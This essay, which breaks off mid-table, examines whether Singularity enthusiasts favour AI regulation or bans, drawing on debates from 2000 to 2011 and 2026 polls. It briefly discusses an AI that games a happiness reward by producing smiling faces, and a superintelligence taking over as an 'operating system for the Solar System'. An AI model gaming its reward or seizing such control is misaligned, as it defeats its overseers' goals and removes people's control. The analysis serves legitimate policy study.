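# Do Singularity enthusiasts support regulation or bans to reduce AI risk?

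## Who counts as a Singularity fan and which policies are in question

The technological Singularity is a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict. Some people expect it within decades, and some of those look forward to it because they hope it will end disease, poverty and ageing. Critics often say that these enthusiasts oppose the public policies that would make advanced AI safer. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on whom they count as an enthusiast and which policies they mean, and people use both terms loosely.

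### The basic ideas

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the word "Singularity" its present sense. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1983 column in *Omni*, in which Vinge predicted that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that humans would have the means to create such intelligences within thirty years. He also raised the policy question of whether anyone could avoid such progress and, if not, whether anyone could guide events so that humans survived.

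The meaning soon drifted, and by 1999 a columnist was using "Singularity" simply for the pace of technological change, including the steep growth in processing power. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What is the singularity?*, reposted a letter he had written to complain that this was not the historical meaning. Gordon Worley's early guide, *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, connected the two senses through a feedback loop in which an AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and designs the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Worley conceded that the real process would not be so simple, and physical limits would stop the series at some point. But the calculation explains why many believers expect little time to react once the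 process has begun.

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*, an FAQ that transhumanists have been revising since the late 1990s, counts scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those tasks. It also distinguishes a mind that is only faster than a human's from one that is qualitatively better, on the grounds that no amount of speed would turn a dog's brain into a person's.

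An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. The enthusiast organisation Humanity+ counts a superintelligence that serves only its programmers, or the corporation that commissioned it, as an existential disaster even if people survive, because it would permanently exclude most of them from the future. The organisation puts the total probability of an existential disaster at 20 per cent or more. It also describes protection against such disasters as a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they paid, so each party has too little selfish reason to pay. Economists usually take that as an argument for government action.

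### From believer to activist

Mark Plus, a contributor to futurist circles, coined "singularitarian" in 1991. The Extropy Institute's *Lexicon of Terms* gives the original meaning as one who "believes the concept of a Singularity", but Yudkowsky remembered it as someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. Under either definition, the word described an opinion about the future, so a person who dreaded the Singularity could have qualified.

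By March 1999 "singularitarian" meant more than that. The announcement of a new mailing list, *LIST: Singularitarians*, described people who wanted to bring the Singularity about "as fast as possible" and ruled out general futuristic debate in favour of practical efforts. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) then explicitly defined a singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". In a remark preserved on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, he later recalled that Plus had not done much with the word and that he had asked for and received ownership of it.

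Only four of the nine principles belong to the definition. One of these, Globalism, excludes anyone who wants a private Singularity, such as a person who hopes to upload their own mind first and leave everyone else behind. The other five describe what most singularitarians thought, and Yudkowsky allowed that people could reject most of the principles and still call themselves singularitarians. Nonsuppression, meaning opposition to banning or regulating the development of a technology, is one of those five. So according to Yudkowsky, who organised the first self-declared singularitarians, hostility to regulation was common among them but not a condition of being one.

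Safety was an early concern among Singularity enthusiasts, though it was in some tension with their desire for speed. Worley wanted the Singularity "as soon as possible and as safely as possible", and asked frightened readers to work on safe versions of the technology and not to block it. Humanity+ describes singularitarians as people who insist that smarter-than-human intelligence come with ethical sensibility.

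The meaning of "Singularitarian" then became vague again. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularized the idea of the Singularity, applied the word to anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. *Singularitarianism*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong (by steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala), notes that others use it for anyone who predicts a Singularity, which is roughly what Plus originally meant. The entry adds that Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the activists rename themselves the "Elder Singularitarians".

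A current example is the futurist David Wood, who has the word "Singularitarian" on his business card. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, he ties the word to a set of views about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the common sense and general knowledge of a human. Wood holds that AGI is possible, that it could arrive within a few decades, that humans will find it very hard to control once it starts to emerge, and that the result could be dreadful or wonderful. A person can hold all of these views without wanting AGI soon. Wood has drawn up his own principles for managing the transition, and he argues for acting to prevent the damage before the system exists.

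One definition that fits most of this history is that a singularitarian thinks a Singularity is likely, thinks it is desirable if people guide it well, and acts to bring about a good one. This excludes people who only predict a Singularity or who dread it under any conditions, but includes someone who wants one and would gladly wait fifty years for it to be safe.

### The neighbours

Transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing, are a wider group than singularitarians. Humanity+ lists singularitarianism as one of several currents within transhumanism, and many transhumanists decline the narrower label. Cannon (2016), in *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*, describes how people hear someone's enthusiasm for Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power, and wrongly assume that person holds other singularitarian beliefs.

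Transhumanists were arguing about the role of the state well before AI became an election issue. The Extropians were the libertarian wing. Max More and T. O. Morrow launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992, and More's brand of transhumanism stressed individualism, optimism and the market. Yudkowsky traced the singularitarians' descent through "transhumanist anarchocapitalism", which partly explains their early distaste for regulators. Technoprogressives, also called democratic transhumanists, want the same technologies together with social equality and democratic control over their use. The sociologist James Hughes, one of their leading writers, complained in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* that "elitist, male, American libertarianism" had produced much of the movement's politics and had left it poorly equipped to answer worries about equity and safety.

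Accelerationists, who may or may not expect a Singularity, want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and regard most restraint as harmful. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one prominent text from each of three camps. The accelerationist text is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who casts regulators as obstacles to progress. The text from those who fear extinction is *The Problem*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls for an international effort to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. The third text comes from scholars who concentrate on present harms such as surveillance and bias, and who tend to favour regulation. One document per camp cannot show how many people in the camp agree with it. But MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute to help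 bring the Singularity about, now takes the opposite side from the accelerationists.

AI optimists are another group. In opinion polls, the term means someone who expects AI to do more good than harm. A nurse who likes the new transcription software at work would count, even if they have never heard of the Singularity.

Some critics treat several of these groups as one. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a close relative of Extropianism), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means a community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to improve human reasoning. Effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as they can, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap,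 share intellectual forebears and descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that their talk of utopia and extinction helps justify building unsafe systems.

Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, objects that Torres writes as if everyone who accepts one of these ideas accepts all the others. Brennan's article appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, so Brennan is hardly neutral, but the main example is hard to rebut. The label covers both Yudkowsky, who now wants an indefinite pause in AI research, and Andreessen, who thinks that people who push for delay are responsible for deaths. Brennan grants that the two men share premises that would surprise an outsider, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will do much to determine the future, much as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections. That concession seems fair, but even if Gebru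 and Torres are right about the ancestry of these ideas, their label would be of little help in predicting what a given person thinks about regulation.

### A ladder of policies

"Regulation" is at least as broad a term as "Singularity fan". In rough order of strictness, the main options run from non-binding promises to a worldwide ban.

| Rung | What it involves | What a developer may still do |
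|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidelines | Companies promise good practice and face no legal penalty for breaking the promise | Anything the law already allows |
| Disclosure and audits | Companies must publish facts about their systems or admit outside inspectors | Release a system that the inspectors dislike |
| Binding safety standards | The law sets requirements and punishes breaches | Build without prior permission, if the system complies |
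| Licensing | A regulator must approve a system before training or release | Build whatever the regulator approves |
| Pause | Some kinds of development stop until a date or until a condition holds | Resume afterwards, and carry on with other work meanwhile |
| National ban | One country prohibits a kind of AI | Build it in another country |
| Global ban | All countries prohibit it, or nearly all | Build only other kinds of AI |

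A person can consistently support milder policies and reject stricter ones, and Humanity+ comes close to doing so. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called for relinquishment, or deliberately giving up a line of research. His broad version covered all of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, while a fine-grained version would cover only specific dangerous designs. The transhumanists answered that a worldwide ban was unrealistic and might put those who obeyed it at a disadvantage to those who did not. They preferred to slow harmful technologies while speeding up protective ones, and for AI near human level they wanted to "prevent unfriendly or unreliable AI systems". Preventing such systems would seem to require an enforceable rule, though their answer doesn't include one.

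The order of the rungs is not strict either. Someone who fears losing a race to a rival country may reject a national ban but accept a global one, because the global ban would also bind the rival. A licence whose conditions no system could meet would amount to a ban. Scope matters as much as severity, since a rule may apply only above some level of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and so leave most developers unaffected. In 2000, Yudkowsky opposed suppressing the development of dangerous technologies but was "fully in favor" of suppressing their proliferation, as with nuclear weapons. Some people support only a conditional ban, for example one that applies if nobody can prove the system safe. A yes-or-no question about "regulating AI" would miss nearly all of these distinctions.

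An invented example shows how much the answer depends on who counts as a Singularity fan and which policy is in question. A futurist club has 100 members, all of whom expect a Singularity. Forty are activists who work to make it go well, 20 are accelerationists who want AI as fast as possible, and 40 are reluctant believers who expect it without looking forward to it. A pollster asks whether they support compulsory audits and a global ban on superintelligence. Among the activists, 36 support audits and 12 support the ban. Among the accelerationists, the figures are 4 and 0, and among the reluctant believers, 32 and 20. If "singularitarian" has its 1991 meaning, 72 per cent of singularitarians want audits and 32 per cent want the ban. If it means only the activists, the figures are 90 and 30 per cent. Among the accelerationists alone, 20 per cent want audits and none want the ban. Accurate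 figures could therefore support both a report that Singularity fans back regulation and a report that they oppose it.

### What kinds of evidence there are

The evidence consists of statements, surveys and political conduct. Essays, interviews and signed letters show what a named person thought on a given date and, usually, why. A single statement can disprove a sweeping claim, such as that no singularitarian endorses a ban. But statements are weak evidence of how common a view is, because people who write manifestos are seldom typical of those who read them. They also go out of date. Yudkowsky's Nonsuppression principle, for example, is good evidence of his views in 2000 but very poor evidence of his views now.

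Surveys can measure proportions if they reach the right people, but singularitarians are hard to sample randomly because nobody keeps a register of them. Researchers must either question members of a club or website, who may differ from those who never joined, or question the general public and use a stand-in such as AI optimism, which may not reliably identify singularitarians. Wording is also a problem, because a respondent who agrees that AI needs "regulation" might mean audits or anything stricter.

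Political conduct means lobbying, donations, votes and campaigns. People spend money or risk their reputations on it, so it shows commitment better than a survey answer does, and it has a more direct effect on which laws pass. But a company that lobbies against a licensing bill may be protecting its profits, and its executives may have no view about the Singularity. Spending is also a poor measure of how many people hold a view, because a few rich accelerationists can outspend thousands of people who would welcome licensing but have never written to a legislator about it.

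## What Singularity advocates said about regulation from 2000 to 2011

In April 2000, *Wired* published Bill Joy's call for relinquishment, which prompted several leading Singularity enthusiasts to say publicly which restraints on technology they would accept. Joy, who was not an enthusiast himself, said his unease began in the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil and received part of a forthcoming book in which people achieve near-immortality by merging with machines.

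### Joy's case

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a self-replicating machine or organism could keep spreading after a single accident. He also thought small groups would be able to build these things without rare materials or large facilities, so knowledge alone would be enough for mass destruction. He relied on other people's guesses about the size of the risk. The philosopher John Leslie had put the chance of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who was often accused of optimism, gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through".

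Joy argued for relinquishment after rejecting two alternatives. He thought colonising space would leave most people behind, and the colonists might well take the danger with them. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a defensive shield that would act as an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy feared that it might attack the biosphere itself, and he doubted that anyone could build such shields in time. He concluded that the remaining option was to limit development and "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". As a precedent, he cited the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, a policy later written into international treaties on biological and chemical weapons.

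The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested. The United States gave up weapons it had concluded would make it less secure, since others could copy them cheaply once they existed, but companies and patients expect to gain from AI and biotechnology. Joy admitted that enforcement would need inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons also had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after signing it. Still, Joy did address how inspectors could tell forbidden work from legitimate work, and he was right that verification gets harder as the two look more alike.

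### Kurzweil and More reply

Kurzweil accepted that the dangers were real but objected to banning the whole field of nanotechnology. He pointed out that a government could not cancel it like a single project, because miniaturisation leads to it and many teams were working towards it for unrelated reasons. He argued that a ban would deny treatments to people with cancer, ruin any country that obeyed it, and push the work underground, where the least responsible people would end up with all the expertise.

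Kurzweil endorsed fine-grained relinquishment and gave two examples from nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, wanted nanotechnologists to agree not to build anything that could replicate in a natural environment. Another proposal would ban self-replicating devices that carry their own instructions. Each device would have to get its instructions from a central server, which could withhold them. Kurzweil also supported oversight by regulatory bodies and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. The best-known Singularity enthusiast of the time therefore supported something close to binding safety standards, plus a ban on a few designs.

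The claim that a ban would drive work underground is plausible for anything a few people can do in a small laboratory, which is how both men imagined designer germs being made, but much less plausible for work that needs a huge, conspicuous plant. Even if some work did continue in secret, it would usually move more slowly than an open industry, so a ban could still delay the technology. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much more dangerous the secret work would be, which Kurzweil did not estimate.

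Kurzweil cited computer viruses as a reason for reassurance. People had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but defences improved and the damage stayed small compared with the benefits of computing. He acknowledged that computer viruses seldom kill anyone, but said this strengthened his case because people would respond far more seriously to a lethal threat. However, those defences improved through thousands of attacks that everyone survived, and a first failure that killed most people would leave few people, if any, to learn from it. His specific safeguards were also for nanotechnology, and he had nothing comparable for AI.

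The Extropian leader Max More took a harder line in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), calling global relinquishment unworkable and ethically appalling. He argued that six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies with such large medical and military benefits, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because responsible people would stop work while people full of hatred and authoritarian ambition continued. He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster so that they would have the best defences. He was open to some voluntary, fine-grained relinquishment where a safer technical path existed.

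The nuclear comparison supports More's argument less than he wanted. The weapons did spread, but about eighty years after the first one only nine countries have them, so imperfect controls can still matter a great deal. His point about disarmament assumes that a dangerous technology protects whoever holds it. This is roughly true of a vaccine but false of an AI that its makers cannot control, since a careful country that built one would be in the same trouble as a careless one. More did call for further thought about limiting runaway AI. But his main suggestion was that people should absorb each advance into their bodies and organisations, which works only if the advances come slowly enough for people to keep up.

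More compared Joy's ethical reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. He said Joy had similarly framed the choice to favour his conclusion. In More's estimate, relinquishment had practically no chance of working, and everyone whom the abandoned technologies might have saved would die. He described ordinary ageing and death as a "serial extinction" already in progress. His objection about these deaths is fair, because Joy wrote little about the people who would die waiting. But More also wrote that even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for someone who values the unfettered search for knowledge. This position is odd, because More wanted people to live indefinitely and extinction would also end the human search for knowledge.

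### A challenge to name one rule

In 2000, Yudkowsky listed opposition to regulation among the usual singularitarian views. In 2001, he complained on the Extropians' mailing list that Joy treated a 60 per cent risk of extinction and a 20 per cent risk as identical disasters. He thought that a person who cannot tolerate any such risk will fail to choose the smaller one. He believed that slowing down would increase the risk, and one of his worries was secret work by rogue factions.

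That year Yudkowsky also published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length plan for "Friendly AI", meaning AI that would remain benevolent towards people however intelligent it became. In its policy chapter, he marked regulation and relinquishment with minus signs and "selective support" with a plus sign.

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin who also expected a Singularity, attacked this position in May 2003. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard 2003) quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable" and his view that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle the safety problems. Hibbard replied that the researchers would have little say. He argued that corporations would build AIs to pursue profit and governments would build them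 to pursue power, and that only a strong public movement behind strict laws could make either do otherwise.

Yudkowsky answered within a day and did not dispute either quotation. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger came from those who might do it by accident. He knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written the guidelines themselves. He listed six assumptions he saw behind Hibbard's proposal and rejected them all, including that government workers could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. It seemed to Yudkowsky that Hibbard expected AI to improve gradually, at about the same rate everywhere. Yudkowsky was worried about a "hard takeoff", in which a single AI improves itself into a superintelligence very quickly. He was willing to "write off as ordinary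 politics" any AI that could not do this.

Later that month Yudkowsky asked for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said every previous advocate of regulation had failed this challenge. Within days, Hibbard proposed that any machine that learns and can perform at least 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would have to start with human happiness as its only source of reward. Software trained by experts would judge happiness from faces, voices and body language.

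Hibbard would enforce the rule through chip factories, because there are few of them. The law could require any chip faster than 10<sup>12</sup> or 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second, a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the threshold, to stop working in large clusters that lacked an inspection certificate. In the strict version of his plan, only a government project modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project could build learning machines above the limit. In the milder version, private teams could obtain licences, but inspectors would sit inside each team and the designers would have to convince them that the system complied. Treaties and an international agency would cover other countries.

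The happiness rule is the weak part, because a powerful system rewarded for happy faces might find ways to produce them without making people happy. The threshold is also out of date, since a single leading AI chip now exceeds 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. The thinking about enforcement has held up better, because Hibbard correctly predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on billion-dollar computers belonging to wealthy organisations.

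His answer also exposed a gap in Yudkowsky's objection. Inspectors would need a theory of safety to recognise a safe design, and nobody had one in 2003, but they would not need one to stop people from running very large learning machines. The strict version of Hibbard's plan was already close to this kind of rule, and Yudkowsky came to favour such a rule many years later.

Hibbard did not support a ban on AI. In an earlier message to SL4, a singularitarian mailing list, he had called a ban technically impossible, and he thought that regulating the research of the day would be counterproductive because nothing yet approached real intelligence. He answered the argument that regulation handicaps those who obey it by saying that outlaws would be handicapped more, because they would have to hide their computers and designers, while a lawful project could draw on the federal budget. His answer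 about countries that declined to regulate was much weaker. He hoped that democracies would become more numerous and more cooperative before the Singularity.

### The Singularity Summits

In May 2006, Stanford was about to host the first Singularity Summit, a public conference on the subject. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) complained that none of the speakers seemed likely to call for government regulation of intelligent machines. Hibbard described one speaker, the environmental writer Bill McKibben, as wanting a total ban on all the radical new technologies, which would include AI. Hibbard relied on statements on the Summit's website, so his letter is evidence about the programme and not about what the speakers said there.

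Hibbard's description of Kurzweil is consistent with the gap in the reply to Joy. Hibbard wrote that Kurzweil had advocated regulation of biotechnology and nanotechnology but was pessimistic about AI, because he thought a greater intelligence would always find a way around the measures of a lesser one. Kurzweil hoped AI would be so closely embedded in human bodies and brains that it would share human values. Hibbard took little comfort in this, given what some humans have done to others.

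James Hughes, whom Hibbard had suggested as the obvious missing speaker, agreed the same day. Hughes wrote that discussions of superintelligence had paid too little attention to regulation. He wanted the technology, and his support for regulation was partly tactical. He expected calls for complete prohibition and thought moderate rules would head them off, as well as reduce the risks of hostile or runaway AI.

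Hibbard was harsher about Yudkowsky, whom he described as clear about the dangers of AI and "equally clear about his contempt for any regulation". He added that the Singularity Institute appeared to intend to build the first AI itself, and that this AI would take over the world before governments could react. He then sent the Summit a question for Yudkowsky (Hibbard, 2006), asking how, if that was not the plan, anyone would enforce a friendly design except through government.

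The part about taking over the world has some basis. In 2001 Yudkowsky had written that a Friendly AI would probably become a kind of operating system for the Solar System. It would stop people from attacking or tormenting one another, and would let everyone alive choose between uploading their mind and staying behind on Earth. He called this his personal opinion and held that the AI's programmers had no right to decide it. Many people would still call this a takeover, though the institute would not have been in charge.

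"Contempt for any regulation" is less accurate. In a chapter on AI for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies by how much cooperation they require. A unanimous strategy fails if even one party defects. He put most attempts to halt or relinquish a technology in this class and called them impossible. A majoritarian strategy works if most people go along with it. He considered slowing a dangerous technology to be usually majoritarian, requiring a political movement and probably decades. A local strategy requires only one determined group. He observed that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but far easier than bringing about global political change.

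Yudkowsky argued that which strategy can work depends on how AI behaves. If no single AI could do catastrophic damage, and somebody knew how to build a safe one, it might be enough for most AIs to be safe. Legislation could then, he suggested, require researchers to publish their safety strategies or penalise those whose AIs caused harm. But if the first AI to cross some threshold of self-improvement would determine everyone's future, somebody had to make that AI safe at the first attempt. Yudkowsky thought such sharp jumps likely. He also reasoned that a plan for slow AI fails catastrophically if AI turns out to be fast, while preparing for fast AI does little harm if it turns out to be slow. He therefore aimed at the local strategy and meant to switch if no jump came.

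Hibbard had therefore described the strategy correctly but was somewhat unfair about the attitude. Yudkowsky could see a use for disclosure and liability laws, but only under conditions he did not expect. Even in 2003, he had said that he could imagine workable rules in theory but could not write them.

His dismissal of bans is more open to question. A ban on AI needs unanimity only among those who are able to build it. It seemed possible to him then that anyone with a clever idea and a modest grant could do so, which would make unanimity hopeless. It would be difficult but not absurd if only a few companies and governments with enormous computers could build AI.

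Hughes did speak at the 2007 Summit in San Francisco. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes 2007), he told the audience that his background was in bioethics, politics and public policy, and added, "Apparently some of you hate that, I've just heard." Taken at face value, he was repeating what somebody had just told him about an unknown number of people, and he was also joking about sounding like Darth Vader. At most, the remark suggests that the friction was familiar enough for a speaker to tease people about it.

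The rest of Hughes's talk is better evidence. He agreed with the singularitarians that human-level machine minds were likely and dangerous, but could not see why people who admitted the possibility of an apocalypse still wanted to go "full speed ahead". He argued that people who take nuclear war seriously work on arms control and diplomacy rather than relying on three men in a computer laboratory to save everybody. He pointed out that about 40 countries had agreed in 1996 to restrict trade in supercomputers and encryption software, and he wanted futurists to talk to the officials who negotiate such agreements. He thought that minds with dangerous abilities should need licences, as drivers do, that perhaps only governments should own the most powerful systems, and that some technologies might need to be banned. He closed by suggesting that delaying the Singularity may sometimes be preferable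 to being dead.

Hughes also acknowledged that the international police force in his scheme would probably need powerful AI of its own to deal with rogue AI, and he compared its officers to a soldier trying to control an elephant on a battlefield. He hoped to narrow the gap between the officers and their AI by improving human intelligence, but he conceded that the security structures might never be strong enough. This is a serious weakness in a system that licenses superintelligence, but a much smaller one in a system that stops people from building it.

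Hughes spoke of singularitarians as if he weren't one, but he meets the broad definition because he said he believed a good Singularity was possible and looked forward to it, and he was working to make it safer. He later wrote at more length on global regulation. Opponents of regulation had begun to cite the danger of an arms race. According to LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, the legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that governments should fund research rather than try to regulate it, partly because of this danger.

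### "Governments are not going to stop us"

In June 2011 the novelist Charles Stross, who had often written fiction about the Singularity, published an essay arguing that it would not happen. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) highlighted his prediction of increasingly attentive machines that respond to people's needs. In a passage reprinted in CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity*, Stross wrote that such a machine would be no more likely to bootstrap itself to a higher intelligence than a person's right hand is to "grow a motorcycle".

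Michael Anissimov, whom the website of Hughes's institute, IEET, identified as belonging to the Singularity Institute, replied that he and his allies wanted AIs that do bootstrap themselves. "Governments are not going to stop us," he wrote, and if one country shut them down, they would go to another. The quotation comes second-hand from *revolution within reason*, a post on the website of The New Atlantis, a journal that often criticised transhumanism. The same post is the source for the claim that Stross had suggested reasons to regulate AI research heavily.

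Anissimov's defiance is hard to dismiss, even though he said he would do whatever it took "within reason" and one employee's angry blog post is not an organisation's policy. It is more telling from someone who worked for an AI safety organisation than it would be from a software executive. His threat to move abroad is, if anything, a reason to want a global ban.

A day earlier, Anissimov had asked his readers to give at least 5 per cent of their income to reducing existential risk. In another post, a writer for The New Atlantis argued that this sort of caution helped the cause it appeared to restrain. The writer claimed that Anissimov, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Kurzweil and the other self-described responsible transhumanists "function as a sort of disinformation campaign", because whenever someone called the project reckless, other enthusiasts could point to the people thinking about the risks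 and then go back to wanting the technology. As an example of shallow caution, the writer cited Anissimov's praise for a scheme to warm the planet deliberately. Anissimov withdrew the praise after someone reminded him that the scheme might release methane and cause catastrophic warming.

Anissimov defended himself by saying that his writing always stressed that technology fails, and that only transhumanists draw attention to the technologies whose failure could cause extinction. Joy's essay shows that the second claim was wrong. A reader of the post made the better point that the technology would arrive whatever anyone thought of it, and that imperfect ethical rules were more likely to end well than no rules. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues had described the Singularity Institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a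 catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, in which machines repeatedly make themselves smarter.

Singularity advocates' statements of purpose cannot settle whether those statements were a cover, because a suspicious reader could take more caution as better cover. A fairer test is whether the cautious writers were willing to give anything up, and by that test the record up to 2011 is mixed. Hughes said he would accept a delay, and Kurzweil would forgo a few designs in nanotechnology. Yudkowsky put safety ahead of speed in his own work but thought it futile to ask everyone else to stop, so an observer in 2011 had some reason for suspicion. His later endorsement of a ban makes it hard to believe that his warnings were ever a pretence.

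### How many followers agreed

Several people who knew the movement thought that hostility to regulation was common in it. In 2003 Hibbard wrote that most members of the SL4 list wanted AI without regulation. He had been arguing with them for weeks, but he could judge only from those who posted. The critic Dale Carrico suspected some enthusiasts of opposing democracy itself. Carrico (2007) feared that talk of superintelligence and nanotechnology distorted public deliberation, and that this was sometimes intended. An anonymous commenter on Carrico's blog, who was much more sympathetic to the movement, agreed that libertarian ideologues and followers of the novelist Ayn Rand were "prevalent" in transhumanist circles, though the commenter did not share their politics.

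An insider, a critic and a sympathiser all had the same impression, which is some evidence for it. But none of them counted how many people held each view, and all three were describing people who argued online about the far future. Those people must have been a small and opinionated fraction of those who had read Kurzweil and hoped he was right. A critic writing in 2011 could fairly have said that some of the movement's leading voices were hostile to regulating AI and that others in the movement openly disagreed with them. The critic would have needed a survey to say that singularitarians in general opposed regulation.

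## What polls show about AI optimists and regulation

Surveys of the general public can supply part of that missing count, because pollsters can ask the same people what they expect from AI and what they want governments to do about it. Most respondents have probably never thought about the Singularity, so these surveys can identify AI optimists but not singularitarians. They do test a milder version of the critics' charge, that people who like AI don't want it regulated.

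### What two headline figures leave open

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania polled 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 17 per cent expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next ten years, and 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

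These two figures do not show what the optimists think about regulation. The 65 per cent who said "too little" could include all of the optimists, who made up 17 per cent of the sample, or none of them.

The same reasoning works for any two answers from one sample. The smallest possible overlap is the sum of the two percentages minus 100, or zero if that is negative. The largest is the smaller of the two percentages. In the Annenberg poll, 17 plus 65 is 82, so the minimum is zero.

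Poll totals can show whether AI optimists support regulation if nearly all respondents hold one of the two views. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported that 34 per cent of American adults thought AI would do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives, and 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Those figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least 20 per cent of respondents held both views, or about 59 per cent of the optimists. The true share is almost certainly higher, because this minimum assumes that everyone who did not support the standards was an optimist.

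### The answers of the keenest optimists

In Annenberg's poll, 83 per cent of people who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little. So did 57 per cent of those who expected equal amounts of good and harm, and 43 per cent of those who expected a very positive impact. In this last group, 53 per cent said the government had done about the right amount.

Demand for regulation therefore weakens as optimism grows, as the critics would expect. But 43 and 53 per cent add up to 96, so at most about 4 per cent of the keenest optimists can have said that the government had done too much. Nearly all of them wanted more regulation or were content with the amount they had. A critic could reply that being content was not much of a concession in early 2026, when the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI. That is a reasonable objection if one thinks advanced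 AI needs licences or binding standards, but being content with the existing rules does not make these people opponents of regulation in the way that Andreessen is.

The most optimistic respondents made up only 7 per cent of the sample. Their figure alone narrows the earlier range of 0 to 17 per cent to about 3 to 13 per cent. The range remains wide because the people who expected a somewhat positive impact could have answered either way.

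Another American poll found more support for regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 21 October, found that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12 per cent wanted less. Among those who said they love the technology, 57 per cent wanted more. Navigator, which provides polling and messaging advice to progressive politicians and campaigners, concluded that even AI's "biggest fans" want more regulation.

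The two polls differ less than they appear to on whether the biggest AI fans want more regulation. Navigator found that a majority did, while Annenberg found that 43 per cent did. Annenberg's figure is based on only about 93 people, 7 per cent of its sample, which gives a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points after weighting. Its result is therefore compatible with anything from 30 to 56 per cent. Navigator's summary doesn't give the size of the group who love AI, but if the group was small, its margin of error would be similarly wide.

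The two pollsters also categorized people differently. Annenberg asked for a forecast about the country, while Navigator grouped people by how they feel about the technology. Someone who loves using a chatbot but expects AI to be bad for the United States would count as a fan for Navigator and a pessimist for Annenberg. Opinion may also have changed between the polls. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) had already described support for more regulation as significant and similar across the parties in December 2025, and Navigator's overall figure rose six points between then and October 2026.

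Keen AI optimists in the United States seem to be split fairly evenly between wanting more regulation and accepting the current amount. Very few of those in Annenberg's poll wanted less.

### Heavy users

Pollsters can also sort people by how much they use AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the spring poll with one of 1,320 people that the centre ran from 16 June to 19 July. Both times, the centre asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Heavy users had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and light users had used it once, twice or a few times. The table gives percentages for spring and then for summer.

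| Use of AI in the past month | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67, then 71 | 18, then 15 | 14, then 13 |
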